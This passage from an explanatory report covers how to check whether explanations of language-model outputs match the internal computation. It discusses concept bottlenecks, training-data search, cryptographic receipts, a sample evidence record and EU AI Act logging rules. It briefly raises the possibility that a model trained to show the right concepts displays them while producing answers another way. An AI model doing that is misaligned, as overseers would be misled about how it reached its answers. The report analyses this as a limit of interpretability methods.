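The names therefore seem reasonable, but the smaller model may still attach them to the wrong texts. On texts it had not trained on, its labels averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Mistral gave these ratings too, so they are not an independent check.

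### Splitting a logit exactly

Just before Steerling computes its logits, the concept module splits the final activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

Here *k* is the sum of the known concepts and *u* the sum of the unknown ones. Each concept has a fixed direction, which the module multiplies by the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because a logit is *h* · *W*(*y*), it splits in the same way:

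ℓ(*y*) = *k* · *W*(*y*) + *u* · *W*(*y*) + ε · *W*(*y*).

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers instead of Steerling's 4,096. At the end of "The capital of Uganda is", *h* is (5, 3). The output weights are (2, 2) for "Kampala" and (2, 0) for "Nairobi", so the logits are 16 and 10.

| Part | Adds to *h* | Adds to "Kampala" | Adds to "Nairobi" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "Uganda": 0.5 × (2, 4) | (1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
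| Known concept "capital cities": 0.8 × (2.5, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| An unknown concept: 0.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual | (1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | (5, 3) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

"Uganda" accounts for 4 of the 6 points by which "Kampala" beats "Nairobi". Removing its contribution and changing nothing else lowers the logit of "Kampala" by exactly 6, so the record has perfect agreement for this intervention. The finished Steerling uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, which keeps such a table manageable.

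The totals would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. If someone replaced the direction for "Uganda" with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate, and the column for "Kampala" would still add up to 16. Deleting the concept module from the finished model wouldn't change its answers, because the parts always add up to the activation the network had already computed. The error nodes in an attribution graph guarantee a match in the same way.

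The concepts can be meaningful only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. The model learned to predict the concept labels of each stretch of text and to rebuild its own activations from concepts. Training also randomly dropped some of the residual, so that the output layer had to rely more on the concepts.

### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a logit as

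share = (|*k* · *W*(*y*)| + |*u* · *W*(*y*)|) / (|*k* · *W*(*y*)| + |*u* · *W*(*y*)| + |ε · *W*(*y*)|).

In the example this is (10 + 2) / (10 + 2 + 4) = 75%. For Steerling it averaged 85% after the main training run, 88% after a second, shorter run and 89% after training to follow instructions. These percentages combine known and unknown concepts. In the example, concepts with a label from the library contribute only 10 of 16, or 62.5%. This share matters most to someone who wants to read the record.

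Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, without a residual from the start, it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% with a residual. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers kept the residual.

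Rewarding a model for showing the right concepts might also train it to display them while producing its answers some other way. Guide Labs responds that the concepts feed directly into the logits, so editing them changes the output. This is true of the last step, but the network may have computed its answer well before that.

### What happens before the last step

The 32 layers of attention heads and MLPs before Steerling's concept module are no easier to interpret than those of other models. The split shows that "Uganda" added 6 to the logit of "Kampala", but not why "Uganda" was active. The cause might be the question, a passage in the prompt or an association in the weights. The network might also have computed "Kampala" first and then activated "Uganda" because the two usually occur together. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their guarantee covers specific questions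 about an output, not every neuron and attention head.

To connect an answer to the prompt, the paper uses integrated gradients, moving each input token in small steps from the mask token to its real value. The model trained on masks and on real tokens but not on mixtures of the two, so only the ends of this path are clearly valid, although the paper argues that the model trained on every state along it. Masking a token and running the model again would be a cleaner test, and it matches the paper's definition of input attribution.

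The split also gives no way to predict what happens when someone changes a concept earlier in the network. To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers add its direction to the activations in several layers, and later layers may respond in many different ways. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they steered. Describing the concept in the prompt produced it slightly less strongly than steering did (0.91 against 1.07 out of 2), but the text was much better (1.59 against 0.97).

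Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to steering. They used about 400 million tokens with word-by-word concept labels, and rewarded the model for activating the concept they had added and for writing words typical of it. The steering score rose to 1.25 by the end of the second run. This training makes the model easier to control, but it makes steering weaker evidence of fidelity, because the model may have learned to respond to an added concept in ways that contribute little to its ordinary answers.

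### Concept leakage

A concept can carry more information than its label suggests, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose "capital cities" is twice as active for Uganda as for Kenya, and its direction favours "Kampala" over "Nairobi". The concept then partly means "Uganda". The record would still give the concept's exact effect on the logit, but anyone who relied on the label would misunderstand the answer. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, which an auditor looking for a concept about gender would miss.

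Leakage can develop because training rewards better predictions, and hidden information in an activation may improve them. The researchers tried to prevent this by sometimes replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training. A label for "capital cities" is the same for Uganda and Kenya, so the output layer can't learn to depend on the difference. In a small trial, they compared making this replacement half the time with phasing it out, and had Mistral rate how well the words each concept promotes match its label. The ratings reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the replacement continued and stalled near 2.6 when it was phased out.

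New text from users has no labels, so the model eventually has to work without them. The second training run phased out the labels, and leakage could develop at that stage too. The ratings stayed at about 3.8 afterwards, which is reassuring, but they measure which words a concept promotes, not when it is active.

Known and unknown concepts can also duplicate each other. If an unknown concept carries the same information as "Uganda", some of the credit for "Kampala" will go to a concept without a label. Madsen and colleagues' measure of this overlap, where lower is better, fell from 1.9 to 1.5 in the second run. It then rose to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions, so the version that people would chat with has the most overlap.

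None of the paper's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage. One direct test would be to try to predict the country from the activation of "capital cities". If the predictions are accurate, the label is incomplete.

### What it costs

The main training run used 320 A100 chips for about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 chip-hours, and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The second run added 150 billion tokens. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's weights. In the largest models, a module with the same list of concepts would contain under 1% of the weights. Labelling the training data takes further computation.

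The table shows average benchmark scores, in percent, for Steerling and other models of similar size. The first column averages seven benchmarks and the second averages six, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
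| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling is about 10% below the average of the paper's comparison models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Afterwards it is about 25% below. All of these models are well behind the best ones of 2026. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too many tokens late in the main run and included too little mathematics and code.

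Comparing models with and without the module is a better way to measure how much it reduces performance. The researchers did this with small models and concluded that the reduction is small and stays the same as models scale up. But the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation. The concept module also contained most of the weights in the smallest models, which lowered their performance and made larger models look better by comparison, a bias the researchers acknowledge. Training a second 8-billion-weight model on the same data without the module would answer the question more directly.

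### Finding similar training text

Steerling also comes with a tool that searches its training data. For each stretch of text the model writes, the tool averages the model's activations and converts the average into the format of a separate embedding model, which has turned all 11 billion stretches of training text into lists of numbers. The tool then returns the training text whose numbers are most similar to the converted average.

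Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not cause, and that they don't claim to estimate influence. The company's posts claim more. In February 2026, Guide Labs wrote of the training data that "drove the output", and a month later Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) promised to trace an output to the documents that shaped it. The search can't show which documents drove or shaped an output. For "Kampala", it would probably return pages about Uganda's capital, whether or not removing them from the training data would change the output. It could also miss an influential page that shares only a name with the question, like many of those that TrackStar found.

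Madsen and colleagues argue that such a search is meaningful if it uses the same encoder as the model's predictions. Steerling only approximates this, because the stored numbers come from another model. The team reports that the search finds a known stretch of text among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, but this tests the speed-up of the search, not whether the results affected the answer.

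They compare their search with PRISM, which Ley and colleagues published in 2026. PRISM builds each prediction from a weighted mixture of a few learned prototypes, each linked to a group of similar training examples. If one prototype supplies 60% of the prediction "Kampala", the record can list the examples in that prototype's group. Looking up these examples is about 500 times faster than using influence functions.

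The prototype's weight is part of the computation, so PRISM's record is stronger evidence than the results of a separate search. The link from the prototype to its examples is weaker evidence, because removing the few examples the record lists for a common fact would probably leave the prototype almost unchanged.

### Teaching a model to name its documents

Developers can also train a model to write the name of a training document next to its answer. Khalifa and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). It has two stages:

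1. Give every training document an identifier and train the model on both, so that it learns which identifier goes with which facts.
2. Fine-tune the model on questions whose answers include the right identifier.

They tested this on artificial data, where the right document was known. The model learned to cite its training documents without getting much worse at predicting text, but only when it was trained on varied versions of each document. Huang and colleagues' later *Cite Pretrain* also found that attaching identifiers was not enough by itself.

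Checking whether a model gives the right document identifier for a fact does not test reliance, because the model may produce the fact and the identifier by separate computations. This is true even when an invented fact occurs in only one document. The model must have learned the fact from that document, so a correct identifier gives the true source, but this follows from the data and not from how the model produced the identifier.

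No single document is likely to have much effect on how a model learns a common fact like the one about Kampala. If the model names a document, readers can use it to check the fact, but it doesn't show how the model learned it.

### Two calculations with the same answer

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, studies whether a record can show which of two internal routes a model took when both lead to the same answer. The models in this experiment are tiny and do only one kind of arithmetic. They receive four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each from 0 to 15, and have to calculate

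*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16,

*z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16,

answer = *z*₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The design forces the calculation through these states. The part that computes *z*₃ receives only *z*₂ and *d*, and the part that gives the answer receives only *z*₃.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ is normally 4, so *z*₃ is 21 mod 16 = 5 and the answer is 5. When Belay reruns the model with *z*₂ replaced by 12, *z*₃ becomes 61 mod 16 = 13, and the answer is still 13 mod 8 = 5. Adding 8 to *z*₂ leaves the answer unchanged for every input, because it adds 40 to 5*z*₂, which is the same as adding 8 modulo 16, and the last step removes that 8 by reducing modulo 8.

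Someone who sees only the question and the answer can't tell the two runs apart. Belay therefore had trusted software record *z*₂ and *z*₃ as the model used them. Each record, or receipt, carries a code calculated from its contents and a secret key. If someone changes the 4 to a 12 without knowing the key, the code no longer matches the record.

The verified value of *z*₂ then affects the wording of a short report. A separate text generator writes four sentences, each with six places where it picks one of eight words, such as "Here", "Now" or "Briefly" at the beginning. For each value of *z*₂, four of the eight words are slightly more likely. A single word isn't enough to identify the value, but a detector can compare all the choices with the 16 possible patterns.

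Each run produces eight reports, so there are 8 × 24 = 192 choices. If each one has a 70% chance of being a favoured word, about 134 will match the right pattern, while about 96 will match a wrong pattern by chance. That difference is large enough for the detector to identify *z*₂ reliably.

The numbers in the report are the same for both runs, even in the sentence about *z*₂. So in at least one run, that sentence must give a value the model didn't use, while its choice of words indicates the value it did use.

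### The results

Belay built one version from a simple feed-forward network with 12,648 weights and another from transformers with 546,088. It tested each version on 128 pairs of runs using public examples and 128 pairs using examples sealed before training. A pair passed only if both runs followed the expected calculation, the receipts were valid and the detector found the right value of *z*₂ in both. Every pair passed. Interventions on *z*₂ and *z*₃ also confirmed that the later steps depended on these states.

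These results show that the chain works when every part is built for it. We can learn little about neural networks from the detector's success, because the software sets which words the text generator favours. Belay did not test whether the pattern survives when someone edits or paraphrases the report.

An ordinary language model has no ready-made *z*₂ to record, so Belay also trained three transformers only on the answers. All three answered every test question correctly. Belay then used probes at 20 places in one of these models to try to read *z*₂ from its activations. The best probe was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, but the experiment required at least 70%. Accuracy at telling apart values that differ by 8, such as 4 and 12, was no better than chance. Belay stopped there and did not test interventions or receipts on these models.

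The second result is unsurprising, because the answer is the same for 4 and 12 and the model didn't need to distinguish them. It may not have calculated *z*₂ at all. The answer equals (5*a* + 5*b* + 5*c* + *d*) mod 8, so the model could have added the four terms directly. Belay notes that the information might also be present in a form that a simple probe can't read. Either way, there was no usable state to put in a receipt.

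### Integrity and fidelity

A receipt protects a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since the software made it. It does not ensure fidelity, which is how well the record matches the computation. A signed copy of Haiku's statement that it had carried the 1 would be intact but still false. MYCIN's printed trace had nearly perfect fidelity, but anyone with access to the file could have edited it.

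In Belay's experiment, the fidelity comes from the design of the models and the interventions, and the integrity comes from the receipts. If the recording software had saved the wrong value of *z*₂, the receipt would still have confirmed it. Belay says that the system depends on the software, the verifier and the keys being trustworthy, and that a separate authenticated file would be a simpler and stronger record than the wording. However, the wording stays with the text when someone copies it.

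The receipts also use the same secret key to make and check codes, so anyone who can check a receipt, including the company or an outside auditor, can also forge one. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking, but Belay did not test public verification.

Other systems check how a model was run. Belay cites SafetyNets, which provides a mathematical proof that an outside computer ran a network correctly, and SVIP, which tests whether a provider used the model it claimed to use. Neither shows which computation inside the model led to the answer.

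Integrity matters most when an auditor has only a record made during the run. Guide Labs could sign and store the concept contributions behind each of Steerling's answers. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had altered the recorded contribution of the "Uganda" concept to "Kampala", but would still have to test whether the concept's label was accurate.

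## Writing the record for one claim

Other people can use and repeat the tests in the previous sections only if the investigator records each step exactly. How much there is to record depends mostly on the investigator's access to the model.

### What each level of access allows

Each row of the table assumes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What the record can add | Rough cost for one claim |
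|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often the model gives the answer, whether deleting or editing a passage changes it, whether each source supports it, and the model's citations and stated reasons | 90 runs for three prompts with 30 samples each, or 450 for five wordings |
| Token probabilities | The size of each passage's effect, and the margin over a foil | One run per prompt, plus about 32 to score a long list of passages |
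| Weights | The internal steps | About 1,000 runs to patch every attention head in a typical model with 8 billion weights, or one to two hours of a researcher's time to read an attribution graph. Thousands of chip-hours if nobody has trained a transcoder for the model |
| Weights and training data | Matching training text, the estimated influence of documents, and the effect of removing a group of them | Seconds for a text search once an index exists. Several times the computation of the original training for the most accurate influence estimates, and one new training run to check a removal |

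Token probabilities make a record cheaper as well as more precise, because one run gives a figure that someone with text alone has to estimate from dozens of samples. They also give the margin between two answers. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so

log *p*(Kampala) − log *p*(Entebbe) = ℓ(Kampala) − ℓ(Entebbe).

If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.0024, the margin is about 6, and calculating it doesn't require the weights. But the company has to return the foil's probability, and many foils are too unlikely to appear in a short list of top tokens.

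Training data are usually the hardest to get. Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. But a summary is too coarse to show whether the data included a particular page about Kampala, let alone what effect that page had.

Fields that an investigator can't fill in should stay in the record. "Not accessible", "not tested" and "tested, no effect found" mean different things, and a blank could mean any of them.

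### The fields

A record needs eight fields, along with the name of whoever made it and the date:

1. The exact claim and its contrast. Quote the model's words, name the foil, and mark the token at which you measured the difference.
2. The model version and the prompt. Save the sampling settings, any system instructions and the passages as the model received them, because the web pages they came from may change.
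3. The sources, with support and reliance in separate columns. Name the intervention behind each reliance entry.
4. The internal steps. Note whether they describe the original model or a simplified copy.
5. The model's stated reason, word for word, and whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.
6. The interventions, each with a predicted effect, an observed effect and a tolerance. Include the failed predictions.
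7. Coverage, as a share of the margin.
8. What remains unexplained, including conflicts between methods.

A digital signature can show later whether anyone has changed the finished record.

### A completed record

All numbers in the example below are invented. The model is open, but its developer has not published the training data. The prompt asks for the capital of Uganda and contains two passages, an encyclopedia entry and a hotel advertisement. The margin is the logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Entebbe", with each name treated as a single token.

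| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The capital of Uganda is Kampala [1]", measured at "Kampala". The model named Kampala in 30 of 30 samples. |
| Contrast | Entebbe, with a margin of 6.0 |
| Model and prompt | Example-8B, version 2.1, run on 1 December 2026 with default settings. Full prompt attached. |
| Internal steps | Attention heads that read the encyclopedia entry add 2.7 to the margin. Parts that respond to "Uganda" and "capital" in the question add 2.1. Both figures come from the original model. |
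| Stated reason | "The encyclopedia entry says so", written after the answer |
| Coverage | 4.8 of 6.0, or 80% |
| Unexplained | The remaining 1.2, two failed predictions and one conflict |

The sources have their own table. To measure reliance on a passage, the investigator replaced it with unrelated text of the same length.

| Source | Does it support the claim? | Did the model rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
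| Encyclopedia entry | Yes, it calls Kampala the capital. | Replacing it lowers the margin by 0.4. See the conflict below. |
| Hotel advertisement | No, it only mentions the city. | Replacing it lowers the margin by 0.1. |
| Training documents | Not accessible | As a whole, they are enough. The model named Kampala in 29 of 30 samples without either passage. |

The investigator then used the entries above to predict the results of six interventions, with a tolerance of 0.5.

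| Intervention | Predicted fall in the margin | Observed fall | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the entry (control) | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Replace both passages with unrelated text | 0.5, from the sources | 0.8 | Yes |
| Give the heads that read the entry their output from a run with unrelated text | 2.7, from the internal steps | 2.4 | Yes |
| Do the same to equally many random heads (control) | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
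| Replace only the entry with unrelated text | 2.7, from the internal steps | 0.4 | No |
| Change "Kampala" to "Entebbe" in the entry | 5.4, from the internal steps | 7.1 | No |

The prediction in the last row assumes that the edit makes the heads favour Entebbe by 2.7 instead of Kampala by 2.7. That would leave a margin of 0.6, so the model should still have preferred Kampala. The observed margin was −1.1, which makes "Entebbe" about three times as likely as "Kampala". Some of the entry's influence probably passes through parts of the model that the record doesn't list.

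### Recording a conflict

The two methods give different results for the encyclopedia entry. Replacing the passage lowers the margin by 0.4, while replacing the output of the heads that read it lowers the margin by 2.4. Their average, 1.4, matches neither result and would mislead anyone who used it to predict what happens without the passage. The record should keep both numbers, each with the intervention that produced it.

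The record should also list explanations that would reconcile the results. Perhaps the model copies the name from the entry when the entry is present and gets it from another source otherwise. The advertisement also contains the name, but it can't be the main other source, because removing both the entry and the advertisement lowers the margin by only 0.8. The model therefore most likely recalls the name from its weights when the entry is missing.

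Without the passages, the margin is 5.2. If this explanation is right and the unexplained 1.2 stays the same, the parts that respond to the question should add about 4.0, up from 2.1. Until someone measures this, the explanation should be marked as untested in the record.

For readers who don't want the details, a summary can state that the entry supports the claim and that the model appears to have used it, but would almost certainly have given the same answer without it. The model's stated reason is accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out that the answer didn't need the entry.

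### PROV, a standard format for provenance

Neither the web's standard format for such records nor the EU's AI Act requires a record to match a model's internal computation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted the format, called PROV, in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define it in terms of entities (such as a document), activities (such as one run of a model) and agents (whoever is responsible). The example could begin like this:

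```
used(run, entry)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, run)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, entry)
```

A chatbot's software can log the first two lines automatically, since it put the entry in the prompt and received the answer. The third line is a claim about reliance, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The artist used that paint while making the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from it. By design, the standard doesn't specify how to establish a derivation.

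It does require a chain of use and production, which rules out some false records. If a system finds a document only after the model has finished its answer, as in post-hoc citation, the answer can't derive from that document through that run. But the requirement can't rule out any training document. Training used all of them to produce the weights, and the run used the weights, so a chain leads from every training document to every answer.

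PROV has no built-in relation for support, so the record's support column would need an extension, which the format allows. PROV is better suited to recording conflicting results. A bundle is a named set of statements that can have its own author and date, and several bundles can describe the same thing. W3C's example gives two accounts of one document, one from an author's point of view and one from the consortium's. Similarly, one bundle could hold the result of replacing the passage and another the result of intervening on the heads, so that neither overwrites the other.

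### Logs under Article 12 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. Two of its articles resemble parts of an evidence record, but they apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary chatbot's answer about Uganda would not normally fall under either.

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

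For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to log, as the guide *Record-keeping* points out. The guide suggests giving datasets unique identifiers so that engineers can trace a problem back to the training data. That would help them find the right dataset, but not the relevant documents in it. A bank could probably comply by logging each applicant's data, the score and the time, without recording how the model arrived at the score.

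Article 12 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

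Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Explanations under Article 86

*Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of such a system's output, and the applicant considers that the refusal harms their fundamental rights, they can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

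The bank might reply that a low score led to the refusal and that the score was low mainly because of a short credit history. If the model had actually relied on the applicant's postcode, the reply would be plausible but false. A false explanation arguably isn't meaningful, but Article 86 requires no test that would detect it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86, so Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it may also remove the right to an explanation for those systems.

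The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, may come closer to requiring fidelity. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, describes a case in which an algorithm judged a customer too unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles that produced the actual result. A general account of how credit scoring works would presumably not be enough. BEUC wants Article 86 to follow the same standard, though it notes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation. The paper proposes no technical test of an explanation's accuracy.

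Regulators may be able to get the access that such a test needs. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, a European Commission body, order companies to provide access to certain AI systems, explain them and retain data. The covered systems include many whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office could therefore require a company to keep the prompts, model versions and settings needed to repeat a run.
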